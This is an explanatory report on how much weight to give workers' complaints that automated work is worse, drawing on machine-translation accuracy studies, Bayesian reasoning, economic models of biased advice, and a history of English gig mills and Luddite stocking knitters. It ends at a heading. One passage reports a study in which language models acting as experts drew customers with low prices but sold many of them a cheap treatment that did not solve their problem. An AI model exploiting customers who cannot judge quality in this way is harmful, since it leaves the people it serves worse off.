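# When workers say automated output is worse: how much weight their quality judgments deserve

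## What a complaint about quality claims, and why it is hard to weigh

When a machine takes over part of a trade, people in that trade often object that its output is worse. English stocking and lace workers made this objection to Parliament in the early nineteenth century, and translators, radiologists and programmers have made it about artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, a practitioner is someone who does or did the work that a machine is taking over, and a quality complaint is a practitioner's claim that the automated output is worse than the human work it replaces. Such complaints are hard to weigh because the people best placed to see a flaw are often those who would lose income or standing if the machine succeeded.

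In a hypothetical case, a drug company sells an arthritis tablet that patients must take once a week. For fifteen years, one woman has translated its leaflet into Somali. The company now uses machine translation instead, at a twentieth of her fee, and asks her to check the result. She replies that it is bad and should not go to print. Nobody at the company reads Somali. Her complaint is hard to weigh because she knows more than anyone there about what a Somali leaflet needs, but she will also lose a regular client if the company decides that the machine is good enough.

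Real translation agencies describe the same problem. In *Beyond words*, Palmer (2026) reports on University of Surrey research in which agencies said that when they recommend a better service, clients often mistake their expertise for self-interest. The agencies also said they constantly have to reassure clients that they are not "anti automation". This is the agencies' own account, and they have reasons to describe their advice as expertise, though advice can be both expert and self-interested.

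### What "worse" can mean

The translator's verdict on the leaflet could mean at least six things, and different evidence would settle each.

A worker who says automated output is worse may mean that it contains more errors. Testing that claim requires a human baseline, which is human work judged by the same raters under the same conditions. Without one, a list of forty errors in a machine-produced leaflet proves little, since her own leaflet might contain thirty-five. The raters must also be blinded, so that they don't know whether a person or a machine produced each text.

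Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, used both safeguards at Seattle Children's Hospital. They took 34 sets of discharge instructions, obtained a professional and a machine translation of each in four languages, and divided the texts into 148 sections. Other professional translators scored every section from 1 to 5 without knowing its origin, and the same person always scored both versions of a given text. Across all four languages, the machine translations averaged 2.98 for fluency and the professional ones 3.90. For adequacy, meaning accuracy, completeness and fit to the context, the averages were 3.81 and 4.56.

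A leaflet with two errors can be worse than one with twenty if one of the two turns "once a week" into "once a day". To check a translator's claim that the errors are more serious, someone has to grade each error by its likely consequence, which takes medical knowledge as well as Somali. The Seattle raters scored errors from 1 (harm to the patient) to 5 (no effect), and pediatricians rescored those whose clinical effect the translators could not judge. One line told parents to check the position of a feeding tube before each meal, but the translation referred to a test tube. A translated list of what to expect after surgery included changes in poetry instead of changes in sensation. Martos and colleagues counted any error scored 1 to 3 as clinically impactful, and the results differed widely by language.

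| Language | Machine: sections with a clinically impactful error | Professional: sections with a clinically impactful error | Professional lead in fluency (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 0.70 |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 1.71 |

A Spanish translator who complained that the machine wrote less smoothly would have been right, but these figures would not have supported a complaint that it put more patients at risk. A Somali translator would have been right on both counts. Among the Chinese instruction sets, 20 of the 34 professional translations and 30 of the 34 machine translations contained at least one clinically impactful error, so the complaint "it contains dangerous mistakes" would have been true of both.

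These results come from one tool, a Microsoft neural machine translation system, not a large language model like ChatGPT. Complaints can also go out of date. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone on a client's document in which Google Translate had turned "HIP's asthma program" into asthma of the hip, though HIP is a health insurance plan. ChatGPT got the phrase right when she tried it in 2025, so that complaint no longer applied. But it also gave a literal Spanish version of a water-pollution advertisement about rubber duckies, an image her Mexican colleague had found bizarre in Spanish years before, so that complaint still did.

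The Somali translator might instead be pointing to a latent defect, a flaw that goes unseen at delivery and shows only in use or to a trained reader. Omissions are a good example. One Seattle translation of an asthma plan kept the words "I do not feel good" but dropped the instruction to take rescue medication. Someone who reads only the translation has no way to notice the gap. Experts warn in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news article (Colliander, 2026), that the errors that matter are harder to find in text that sounds natural, so better machines may make this problem worse in one respect.

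To establish a latent defect, trained raters have to compare the translation with the original line by line. When only experts can see a flaw, one expert may have imagined it, so it helps to measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent raters reach the same verdict on the same item. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, which tested machine translation of 310 German radiology reports. All eight of their radiologists reviewed the same 30 reports, and a single reader reviewed each of the other 280.

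Agreement among experts still doesn't prove that the flaw matters to patients. That takes an outcome check, which compares a quality judgment with what later happened, such as whether people who read the machine's leaflet took the tablet weekly. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a 2026 study of Bengali booklets for cancer patients, found more critical errors in machine translation than in professional translation. The complaint about errors was therefore true, but most readers would have struggled with either booklet, since only 16% of participants across both versions correctly understood the aim of the treatment after reading.

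A complaint may also be about craft standards. Perhaps the machine's leaflet is accurate but has a stiff, clumsy tone that no good translator would let through. The test is whether readers who don't know which version they have prefer one or understand it better. If they do neither, the flaw is real by the standards of the trade but makes no difference to this use. *Are Translators Necessary* (2025), in Latin American Literature Today, complains that translation tools trained translators to be satisfied with "good enough" work. That is a serious charge where style is much of what the reader pays for. In research described in the University of Groningen's *Menselijke vertalers blijven nodig* (2025), Ana Guerberof Arenas gave readers a human, a machine and a mixed translation of a Kurt Vonnegut novel, and the human one scored significantly higher on creativity. But creativity would be a fault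 in a dosage leaflet, and the client may know more than the practitioner about whether a flaw in style matters for the intended use. *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators* points out that although translators know more about their own skills, clients usually know more about what they will do with the text.

Some complaints about quality are really about working conditions. Agencies increasingly ask translators to correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing, and pay less for it on the assumption that it goes faster. When it doesn't, Palmer explains, the translator either works unpaid hours or lets quality slip. Time logs and hourly earnings would settle this complaint better than inspecting the leaflet, which can be perfect even if the translator worked in miserable conditions. But working conditions can also affect quality over time. Palmer warns that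 translators who start their careers on post-editing get little chance to develop the judgment that good translation needs. Testing today's leaflets can't confirm or refute that forecast.

Finally, the machine's version may be worse but still worth having because it is cheaper or quicker. Judging this requires evidence about prices, delays and what the patient would otherwise receive. Hospitals commonly wait several days for a professional translation, according to Martos and colleagues, so a family going home tonight may have to choose between a machine translation into Spanish and none at all. The arthritis leaflet, however, is printed once and used for years, so avoiding a wrong dosing interval, which could do great harm, matters more than saving a few days.

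### Why satisfied buyers prove little

When customers keep buying machine translation, that is evidence of acceptable quality only to the extent that they can tell a good translation from a bad one.

In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) restated a distinction he drew in 1970. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they pay. They learn experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. For experience qualities, the buyer's main power is to decline to buy again, which is a considerable power because a producer of bad tuna loses its customers. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot properly assess even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and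 Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new engine or only a small adjustment.

The leaflet has qualities of all three kinds. The company can see the layout before paying, and it will soon find out whether the file works at the printer's. Whether the Somali text gives the right dose is a credence quality, even for the patients, who can read the leaflet but have never seen the original. A patient who takes the tablet daily and falls ill may blame the disease or the drug, and the company, hearing no complaint, stays satisfied and orders again.

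Repeat purchase is therefore weaker evidence of quality for translation than for tuna. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to company figures cited by Colliander. That usage shows that people find the service useful for something, but it is almost no evidence of how accurately the service translates dosing instructions into Somali.

A service can even become more popular while doing its customers more harm. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had people play a market game as consumers who were equally likely to have a big or a small problem. An expert could sell them an expensive treatment that solved either problem or a cheap one that solved only the small one. In one version, language models played the experts, drew on records of earlier games between humans, and could charge only for the treatment they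 gave. These models set attractive prices and drew more customers, but they also sold the cheap treatment to many people who needed the expensive one, and consumers ended up worse off. The game lasted a single round, so nobody could learn from a bad purchase, but repeat buyers of a credence good are in much the same position.

Even so, the buyer should not simply believe the expert. Economists developed the theory of credence goods largely to explain how experts exploit their customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations, which suggests that surgeons sell more surgery to people who cannot judge whether they need it. Similarly, a translator might recommend human work where a machine would do. The literature calls this overtreatment. The opposite fault, undertreatment,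 is providing a cheap service when the customer needs the expensive one. The company with the Somali leaflet cannot tell which of the two it faces.

### The stakes of the other judges

The translator is an interested judge, meaning that she gains or loses by the verdict. So is the manager at the drug company who proposed the saving and would have to explain its failure. *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators* argues that in a negotiation the translator overstates the value of her skills, while the client has every reason to understate what the translation will be worth in use.

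Vendors have the most obvious interest in these claims. The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough to Translate Literature* (2025) reports that Nuanxed, a company that sells AI-assisted book translation, says the technology will bring translators more work. In a press release, Pronto Translations (2026), an agency that sells human translation, announced "persistent" gaps in what AI can do. Either company may be right, but each would have had reason to make its claim even if it were false. Nelson observed the same about stomach remedies, where the maker of the least soothing one still has an incentive to call it the most soothing.

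A worker's interest in the outcome is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. The Seattle raters were professional translators, with an obvious stake in how machine translation performs. Blinding made it much harder for them to act on that stake, and the two who scored the Spanish texts found clinically impactful errors in just as many sections of their colleagues' work as of the machine's. Blinding has limits, since a clumsy phrase can reveal that a text is machine-translated. Its protection also depends on what it hides. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a 2026 study, the translators did not know which of three AI tools had produced a text, which guards against favoritism between tools. Guarding against a grudge toward machines in general requires including human translations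 as well.

### Two mistakes and who pays for them

The company can go wrong in two ways. It can dismiss a true complaint, or it can accept a false one.

If the company dismisses a true complaint, patients are harmed first. Those who take a weekly tablet every day receive seven times the intended dose. The translator loses the work despite having been right, and the company may face consequences later if anyone traces the injuries to the leaflet. If buyers in general make this mistake, the whole trade suffers. Palmer fears what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot see quality choose by price, and cheap, poor services gradually drive out better ones. By then, the people who could have noticed the next bad leaflet would have left the profession.

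Accepting a false complaint about a single leaflet may be harmless by comparison. If the translator charges $600 and the machine costs $30, the company wastes $570. But with a hundred leaflets in forty languages, it wastes $2.28 million and will probably translate into fewer languages, leaving some patients with leaflets they cannot read. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", according to the census estimate that Martos and colleagues cite, and many of them now receive medical documents late or only in English.

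The decision-maker can see the expense more easily than the harm. The manager receives the translator's invoice within the month, whereas an overdose happens to a stranger, perhaps a year later. A manager who considers only what is visible will dismiss too many complaints. A professional body that decides whether its own members are replaceable is likely to accept too many.

The company has a cheaper option than believing or ignoring its translator. It could pay a second Somali translator, who has no contract at stake, to compare the dosing lines of both versions with the English without being told which version is the machine's. Similarly, US law already requires human review of automated translations of medical documents "when accuracy is essential". Whether the second translator's check is worth its price depends partly on how likely the complaint is to be true, and so on the complaint's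 likelihood ratio. That ratio is how often practitioners complain when the output is worse, divided by how often they complain when it is not.

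## How far a complaint should change one's mind

Suppose that before the Somali translator says anything, the drug company thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine's leaflet is worse than hers. Imagine 200 such cases, with the machine's leaflet worse in 100 of them. A disinterested expert, who earns the same whatever the company decides, might complain about 80 of those 100 (a detection rate of 0.8) and 10 of the others (a false-complaint rate of 0.1). Since 80 of her 90 complaints are correct, a complaint from her should raise the company's belief that the machine's leaflet is worse from 50% to 89%.

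To do the same sum from any starting point, it helps to use odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 50% is odds of 1, and a belief of 80% is odds of 4. The chance that the output is worse and the expert complains is the prior chance that it is worse times her detection rate. The chance that it is not worse and she complains anyway is the remaining chance times her false-complaint rate. Dividing one product by the other gives Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

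posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the disinterested expert, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Prior odds of 1 become posterior odds of 8, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

The company's own translator sees flaws at least as well, but she has a contract to protect. If she complains about 95 of the 100 worse leaflets and 60 of the other 100, her likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. The table also includes a non-expert, perhaps an office clerk who can't read Somali but might notice a missing page. All the rates are illustrative, and the starting belief is 50% throughout.

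| Judge | Detection rate | False-complaint rate | Belief after a complaint | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| Interested expert | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Non-expert | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 49% |

After the interested expert complains, the chance that the machine's version is worse is only 61%. It is higher after the clerk complains, because the clerk so rarely complains without cause. The interested expert stays silent about 5 of the worse leaflets and 40 of the others, so if she compares the two versions and raises no objection, the chance falls to 11%. Her silence shifts belief as much as the disinterested expert's complaint does, but in the opposite direction. Praise from someone with a motive to complain is strong evidence for the same reason. Victoria Livingstone's report that ChatGPT got the asthma program right is more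 believable because she is a translator.

Silence counts this way only if the translator has read the text and is free to object. A translator has reason to keep quiet if she fears losing the client by complaining, or if her income now comes from post-editing the machine's drafts. The clerk's silence is nearly worthless as evidence even if he is free to speak, and his case illustrates in numbers the problem with relying on satisfied buyers.

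The company's starting estimate matters too. Given the Seattle hospital results, a company might start at 90% for Somali and 20% for Spanish. The same complaint from someone with a stake in the outcome would then raise its estimate to 93% for Somali but only 28% for Spanish. A disinterested expert's complaint would raise the Spanish estimate to 67%.

### Why five complaints may count as one

If five translators with the interested expert's rates all complain, the company can multiply their likelihood ratios, provided that their errors are independent. This means that once the truth about the leaflet is fixed, one translator's complaint makes another's no more or less likely. Five ratios of about 1.58 multiply to nearly 10, which raises belief from 50% to 91%. If four complained and one stayed silent, belief would instead fall from 50% to 44%.

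Now suppose that all five translators complain only because they share the same fear for the trade's income, so that whenever one complains they all do. The chance of hearing five complaints is then 0.95 if the leaflet is worse and 0.6 if it isn't, the same as for a single translator. The probability that the leaflet is worse therefore stays at 61%, and it would still be 61% if five hundred translators complained.

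The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved the general point in *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities. If two translators, X and Y, both complain about a leaflet, the strength of the evidence that it is bad is the chance that both would complain about a bad leaflet divided by the chance that both would complain about a good one. Each of these is the chance that X complains times the chance that Y complains given that X has. If Y is just as likely to join X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's part is the same in both and cancels, so her complaint adds no evidence to X's. This holds whether she joins X 80% of the time or 40%, as long as the figure doesn't depend on whether the leaflet is bad.

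A second translator's complaint adds evidence if she could have caught the first translator's mistake. She might have compared the texts without knowing the first translator's opinion, or heard the first translator's reasons, looked hard for objections and found that none held up. So a letter that five translators signed at their association's request may count for little more than one complaint. If the five had each marked up a copy of the leaflet separately, their judgments could count for nearly five.

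Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If translators follow a colleague because her past complaints proved right, for example, the size of her following is evidence of her reliability. But a company that can check her record directly has little need to count her followers.

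### Advice from people with a stake

A translator's false-complaint rate depends on what she expects the company to do with her complaints. Economists have studied this as a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who has to act on what the sender reports.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the facts and can say anything without penalty, and a receiver who cannot check what she reports. Economists call this cheap talk. The two have similar but not identical interests. Suppose the machine's faults are equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 1, and the company wants its spending on human correction to match that level. The translator wants it to spend 0.1 more. If the company believed whatever number she gave, she would add 0.1 to the true level, and a company that knew this would stop believing her.

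She can still credibly give a cruder report. A standard formula that Wolitzky (2024) derives for this case in *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes from MIT, implies that she can credibly send only two messages. She calls the leaflet "slightly flawed" if its faults are below 0.3 and "bad" if they are above. The company responds by spending the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A translator who sees faults of exactly 0.3 would like it to spend 0.4, halfway between those amounts, so she gains nothing by misreporting in either direction. If the faults are below 0.3, she prefers the lower amount, and if they are above, the higher. No finer scale would be credible, because she would exaggerate on it. Once her bias reaches 0.25, nothing she says carries any information.

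Sobel and Crawford showed that every equilibrium of their model has this form. It makes honest warnings less informative, as well as exaggerated ones. A clumsy leaflet at 0.35 and a lethal one at 1 are both called "bad", so a translator who has found a lethal error cannot convey how serious it is by complaining more strongly.

The model leaves out conscience, reputation and later fact-checking, all of which can make real advice better than the model predicts. It also assumes a single thing to report. If the sender wants the same action whatever the truth, yes-or-no advice conveys nothing, but comparisons can still be informative. Wolitzky's example is a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds by truthfully saying which is better. Likewise, a translator who wants work and doesn't mind which leaflet it comes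 from can credibly say which of two machine translations is worse. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, since even a slight preference between the two options could determine the answer.

If a company can check a translator's evidence, it can also learn from her failure to show any. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, analyzed a sender who can withhold evidence or be vague about it but cannot forge it. Suppose the leaflet has four dosing lines, and the translator has compared all of them with the English and gains by showing as many errors as she can. If all four are wrong, she shows all four. A translator who shows nothing has therefore found at most three errors, so one who found three will show them to avoid being taken for someone who found fewer. The same reasoning applies to two errors and then to one. Only a translator who found no errors stays vague,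 so the company should treat a bare "it's bad" as a sign that she found none.

Economists call this unraveling, and it requires the company to know that she has looked for examples. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, by Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, shows that it breaks down when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. A translator who had ten minutes with the leaflet may have no examples because she had no time to collect them. If the company wants to draw conclusions from missing examples, it should first pay her for a proper comparison.

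Examples can also be true but misleading. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a review of this theory, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some competitors. The buyer has to wonder about the competitors missing from the chart. Duke University's *Modeling skepticism* (2025) sets out a 1994 model by Hyun Song Shin in which a company's manager may know only part of the truth. He discloses all his good news and suppresses the bad, and investors can't tell how much he suppressed. A translator in his position would show every error she found and none of the lines the machine got right. Three genuine errors in a sixty-sentence leaflet reveal little about the other fifty-seven sentences, so her company should choose the sentences itself if it wants a fair comparison.

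Another remedy is to hear from someone with the opposite interest. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two biased but well-informed experts in turn. If both lean the same way, consulting the second never helps. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a debate with a chance of rebuttal may bring out the whole truth. A company that has heard from its translator should therefore put her objections to the machine's vendor before it asks her colleague. But the model assumes that both experts know the facts, and a vendor's sales team that can't read Somali can't rebut her objections. A second translator with the same bias could also still be useful in practice, because she might catch an error that the first one missed.

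Real experts also have to be willing to search. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered investigators whose effort nobody can observe and whose pay depends only on the decision that follows. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain why a single investigator does a poor job under these conditions. If she finds one good reason for a change and one against it, they cancel, the decision stays the same, and she earns no more than if she had found nothing. She therefore has little incentive to look for both. Having one person look for the case for the machine and another for the case against it works better. Dewatripont and Tirole give a reason to want partisans, provided the partisans can't fake or hide what they find.

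Beniers and colleagues found a weakness in the scheme when evidence turns up over time. Once one advocate has succeeded, the other can at best restore the status quo, so she stops searching unless the company also pays her for that outcome. The company then sometimes pays people who did nothing to earn it. Having the advocates search in turn reduces this waste but takes longer. For a single leaflet, a flat fee to one disinterested translator is probably simpler.

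### Why a complaint that can be checked survives a bad motive

Under all these models, the company has the same reason to ask for specifics. It has to take the translator's word that "the machine's version is bad," but another Somali reader can check whether the third dosing line has "every day" where the English has "every week."

Let the claim be only that this line is wrong, start again at 50%, and use the same complaint rates as before. The company sends the line to a second translator, who confirms a real error 90% of the time and wrongly confirms an imaginary one 5% of the time. Her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 18. If she makes her mistakes independently of the first translator, the ratios multiply:

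| Who made the complaint | Belief before the check | Belief after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 89% | 99% |
| Interested expert | 61% | 97% |
| Someone who would complain in any case | 50% | 95% |

The complainant's motive can change the estimated probability that a complaint is right by up to 39 percentage points before the complaint is checked, and by about 4 afterwards. Even a translator who objects to every machine translation she sees helps by pointing to a specific line, because the company would otherwise have had to pay someone to search the whole leaflet. Her motive still affects how many of her claims the company can afford to check.

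### They would say that

The usual reason for dismissing a practitioner is that she would complain anyway. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The translator will lose income if the company accepts the machine.
2. Someone who will lose income complains whether or not the machine's work is worse.
3. A complaint that would come either way is no evidence that the work is worse.
4. So her complaint is no evidence that the work is worse.
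5. So the company can ignore her and print the leaflet.

The first premise is often true but easy to get wrong. A retired translator loses nothing to automation, and one with a six-month waiting list loses little. The third premise is sound. If workers are as likely to complain when the output is not worse as when it is, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a complaint should not change one's belief.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which has to mean that the translator is *equally* likely to complain whether or not the output is worse. People usually support it with a weaker claim, that workers with a stake in the outcome complain a lot. The translator in the example complains about 60% of the leaflets that are no worse than hers, but her complaints still carry some information because she complains about 95% of the worse ones.

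An interest in the outcome can bring the two rates very close together, though. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If we assume, in favor of the argument from motive, that the nonprofits were always right, that both groups studied similar drugs, and that the companies never criticized a good one, then 62 drugs in 100 deserved a favorable report and 95 would get one from their makers. A favorable report from the maker would raise a drug's chance of deserving it only from 62% to 65%, while an unfavorable one would be close to conclusive. This doesn't require lying, since, as Goldman notes, interests also distort sincere opinions. A translator might also rate a text lower just because she knows that a machine produced it, an effect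 that experimenters have measured separately.

But these were companies judging products they wanted to sell, so the figures count at least as heavily against the machine's vendor as against the translator. Goldman's rule about motives is narrower than the popular one. It says a layperson should prefer the unbiased expert when there is excellent evidence that one is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other basis for choosing. When a vendor and a translator disagree, both have a stake, but Goldman lists four other things a layperson can look at: the arguments each side gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of the two, and their track records.

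Arguments help even when the listener can't fully follow them. If the translator names a faulty line and the vendor replies with its overall accuracy score, the company can see that the vendor hasn't answered her. Goldman warns against giving credit for quick, smooth replies, which coaching can produce. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, a driver who can't diagnose a car can see whether it runs after the repair.

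For a translator, a track record would list the leaflets she objected to and those she passed, with what independent readers later found in each. The company could then replace the invented detection and false-complaint rates with estimates of her actual rates, and with enough of her ratings it could correct statistically for her severity. Unlike the fault in the car example, a dosing error may never be discovered, so the company has to commission checks on old leaflets if it wants a record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for a more pessimistic view than Goldman's, that laypeople's attempts to work out which expert to believe won't reliably take them from doubt to a better justified judgment. That is a further reason for the company to hire someone who can read the line.

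The last step of the argument from motive fails even if all the premises are true. If the translator's complaint is worthless as evidence, the chance that the machine's leaflet is worse stays at 50%, which is not a reason to print it. To lower that estimate, the company needs evidence in the machine's favor, and the vendor's assurance is open to the same objection as the translator's complaint.

### Knowledge that outsiders cannot check

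Practitioners can reply to the demand for specifics that much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully put it into words. A weaver may feel that a cloth will wear badly before she can point to a fault, and a translator may sense that a sentence will confuse an elderly reader without being able to name a rule it breaks. Considering only complaints that quote a specific line would exclude this knowledge.

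Standpoint arguments, which feminist philosophers developed, add that a person's position affects what evidence she comes across. The translator may have relatives who take such tablets, and she may know that they have the leaflet read aloud to them. The manager who designs the quality test may never have thought of that, in which case the test will miss problems that arise when the leaflet is read aloud. Goldman acknowledges that a field which excludes some viewpoints can fail to gather relevant evidence or to see its importance. He also sets aside experts whose expertise is mainly a skill (textile designers are one of his examples), so his advice fits weavers less well than it fits scientists.

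The reply is right about what practitioners can see, but that affects only the detection rate, and the company was mainly worried about false complaints. If the interested translator never missed a flaw, her detection rate would rise from 0.95 to 1, and her complaint would raise belief to 62.5% rather than 61%. Halving her false-complaint rate to 0.3 instead would raise it to 76%.

Tacit knowledge can lower that doubt without being put into words. A translator who can't say what is wrong with a sentence can still go through pairs of unlabeled translations and predict which one in each pair will confuse readers. The company can then try both on Somali-speaking patients. If she is right far more often than chance, she knows something, even if she can't explain it. Agreement with colleagues who haven't conferred is weaker support, because people who trained together can share a prejudice as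 easily as an insight.

Some true complaints will fail every test the company can afford, especially those about harm that takes years to appear. The company can't tell these from complaints that come only from fear of losing work, and it would be wrong to treat either kind as refuted. The standpoint argument is most useful earlier, when someone decides what to test. A translator's claim that the company is measuring the wrong thing takes little time to hear and is often specific enough to check. For example, somebody can find out whether patients have the leaflet read to them.

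## Textiles: what Parliament did with the workers' complaints, 1802 to 1819

In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers brought two complaints about quality to Parliament. Shearmen, who finished woollen cloth by hand, said a machine called the gig mill damaged it. Framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on hand-powered frames, said some employers were selling shoddy goods as sound ones. Both groups stood to lose income, and both wanted a legal ban. Parliament refused both, for different reasons. A committee examined the quality of the gig mill's work and decided the shearmen were wrong. The lords who rejected the knitters' bill hardly discussed whether the goods were bad, because they thought a ban would be wrong either way.

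### The gig mill

Finishers give woollen cloth its soft surface by gigging it, or raising the fibers into a nap, and then shearing the uneven nap level. Hand workers raised the nap by drawing teasels, the hooked heads of a thistle-like plant, across the cloth. A gig mill ran the cloth against a turning drum that carried the teasels. The Old Lawnmower Club's *Gigging Mill Patent No. 4189* explains that gigging and shearing were slow and laborious by hand, and that machines let fewer people finish more cloth each day.

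The shearmen argued that the mill damaged the fabric. Such damage could be hidden, since a drum that pulls too hard may weaken the threads and still leave the surface looking good.

Parliament had banned gig mills in the reign of Edward VI. The House of Commons gave a first reading to a bill "to avoid Gygge Mills" on 7 March 1552. London clothworkers were still complaining about the mills under Charles I. Riots followed when a machine of the same name reached Wiltshire in about 1802, although similar machines had already been running in Gloucestershire for some time. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, it was unclear whether these were the machines the Tudor law had banned.

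The old statutes still mattered because people could bring prosecutions under them. In 1803 the master clothiers obtained an act that suspended the woollen laws, and Parliament kept renewing it. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP Henry Lascelles defended the suspension by saying that the statutes were obsolete and did not fit the present state of the trade. But in a petition of February 1806, also in Hansard, Gloucestershire weavers said that certain clothiers had broken the laws "for their own emolument" and had called them obsolete as a pretext.

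The Commons appointed a committee in March 1806 to settle the matter. The finishers of five counties sent a lawyer, Randle Jackson, and later published his argument as *The speech of Randle Jackson, esq*. The mills threatened the finishers' work and could save wages for the clothiers who used them. The committee also heard from witnesses for Yorkshire's small master clothiers, who feared that factories would reduce them to wage laborers, and from large merchants, who said they were not thinking of building any.

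The members concentrated on the quality of the gig mills' work. Once they were convinced that the machine did not damage the fabric and finished it at least as well as hand workers did, they did not want to enforce the Tudor ban.

That finding deserves some weight, though less than a modern trial would. A fair test would have finished half of each piece of cloth by hand and half by mill, then asked drapers to judge the unlabeled halves, both new and after a year's wear. The committee instead took evidence from people with a stake in the answer. It also favored machinery in general, so its members needed less persuading about this machine. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* attributed the growth of British exports above all to machinery "improving the quality and cheapening the fabrication" of the goods.

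Still, Gloucestershire's experience counted against the shearmen. The county had used gig mills for some time, and the committee described the cloth of the west of England as excellent and, until recently, superior to other cloth. If gig mills generally ruined cloth, Gloucestershire should have had trouble keeping that reputation. This is only rough evidence, since hand workers presumably finished much of the region's cloth.

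The shearmen may also have been right about some cloth and wrong about the rest. William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer, claimed in 1844 that cloth made in Yorkshire before 1813 could not withstand finishing in a gig mill, though West of England cloth could. Hirst had an interest in saying this, because he also claimed to have made the first cloth on which the machines could be used to advantage. But if he was right, a Yorkshire shearman who said in 1806 that the mill spoiled his cloth and a Gloucestershire clothier who said it did his no harm were both telling the truth. A general verdict on the machine would have been misleading, as with the Seattle hospital's translations.

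Hansard's *Woollen trade* records that a dissolution of Parliament delayed any new law; the old statutes survived until 1809. By then the finishers also faced a second machine, the shearing frame, which leveled the nap and let employers dispense with some of their men. The committee of 1806 had treated the frame as largely outside its inquiry, since no Tudor statute covered a new invention. When Yorkshire finishers began breaking machines in 1812, they targeted shearing frames and gig mills and left most other property alone. *The Industrial Revolution* says flatly that the machines did the work "cheaper and better".

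### Cut-up stockings and single-press lace

Framework knitters worked at home or in small shops. Most rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who supplied the work and sold the product, or from outside investors. They paid the rent whether or not they had work, and the hosier paid them by the piece. They had two main complaints about quality, one about stockings and one about lace.

Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, a chapter on the machine-breaking of 1811 and 1812, explains the difference in stockings. A "full-wrought" stocking was knitted as a tube. On a wider frame, a worker could instead knit flat cloth, from which stocking shapes were cut and sewn up at the back. Knitters called these "cut-ups". Cutting knitted cloth leaves open loops along the edge, so the stocking can unravel if the seam gives way. Cut-ups also took much less skill, so hosiers could give the work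 to women and apprentices with little training.

The lace complaint was about the mesh. Makers of single-press lace looped the thread once instead of twice, which made the mesh less secure, and the lace lost its shape after washing. It could pass for the better kind in a shop, so buyers discovered the defect at home.

Both complaints were about what hosiers made on the frames, not about a new invention. Wide frames had long produced pantaloons and other articles without objection. Trouble began when hosiers used them for stockings. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* wrote that knitters were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were of little worth and "deceptive to the eye". The Duke of Newcastle told the government that the cause was a newly invented machine, but the technical history supports the newspaper's account, since the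 stocking frame had hardly changed in sixty years.

The frame-breakers' choice of targets supports the same conclusion. They called themselves Luddites after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In early 1811, men in the village of Arnold removed a working part from frames that made cut-ups, which stopped the frames without doing lasting damage. In November, a crowd broke into a house in Bulwell and smashed every wide frame but left the standard ones. They also had a legal argument, based on a charter Charles II had granted the Framework Knitters' Company. As the knitters read it, the charter allowed only full-wrought hose and let the company destroy frames that made "spurious articles".

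Poor quality was only part of the grievance. Luddites also broke frames whose owners paid reduced rates and, in some instances, frames worked by women. A letter to the hosier George Rowbottom, with a drawing of a gallows, demanded that all work be "full fashion full price and proper size". The writer treated quality and pay as one demand, because a full-wrought stocking required a skilled knitter, who was paid accordingly. Anyone judging the complaint has to separate the two, since a knitter can be badly paid for a well-made stocking.

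### The inquiry of 1812

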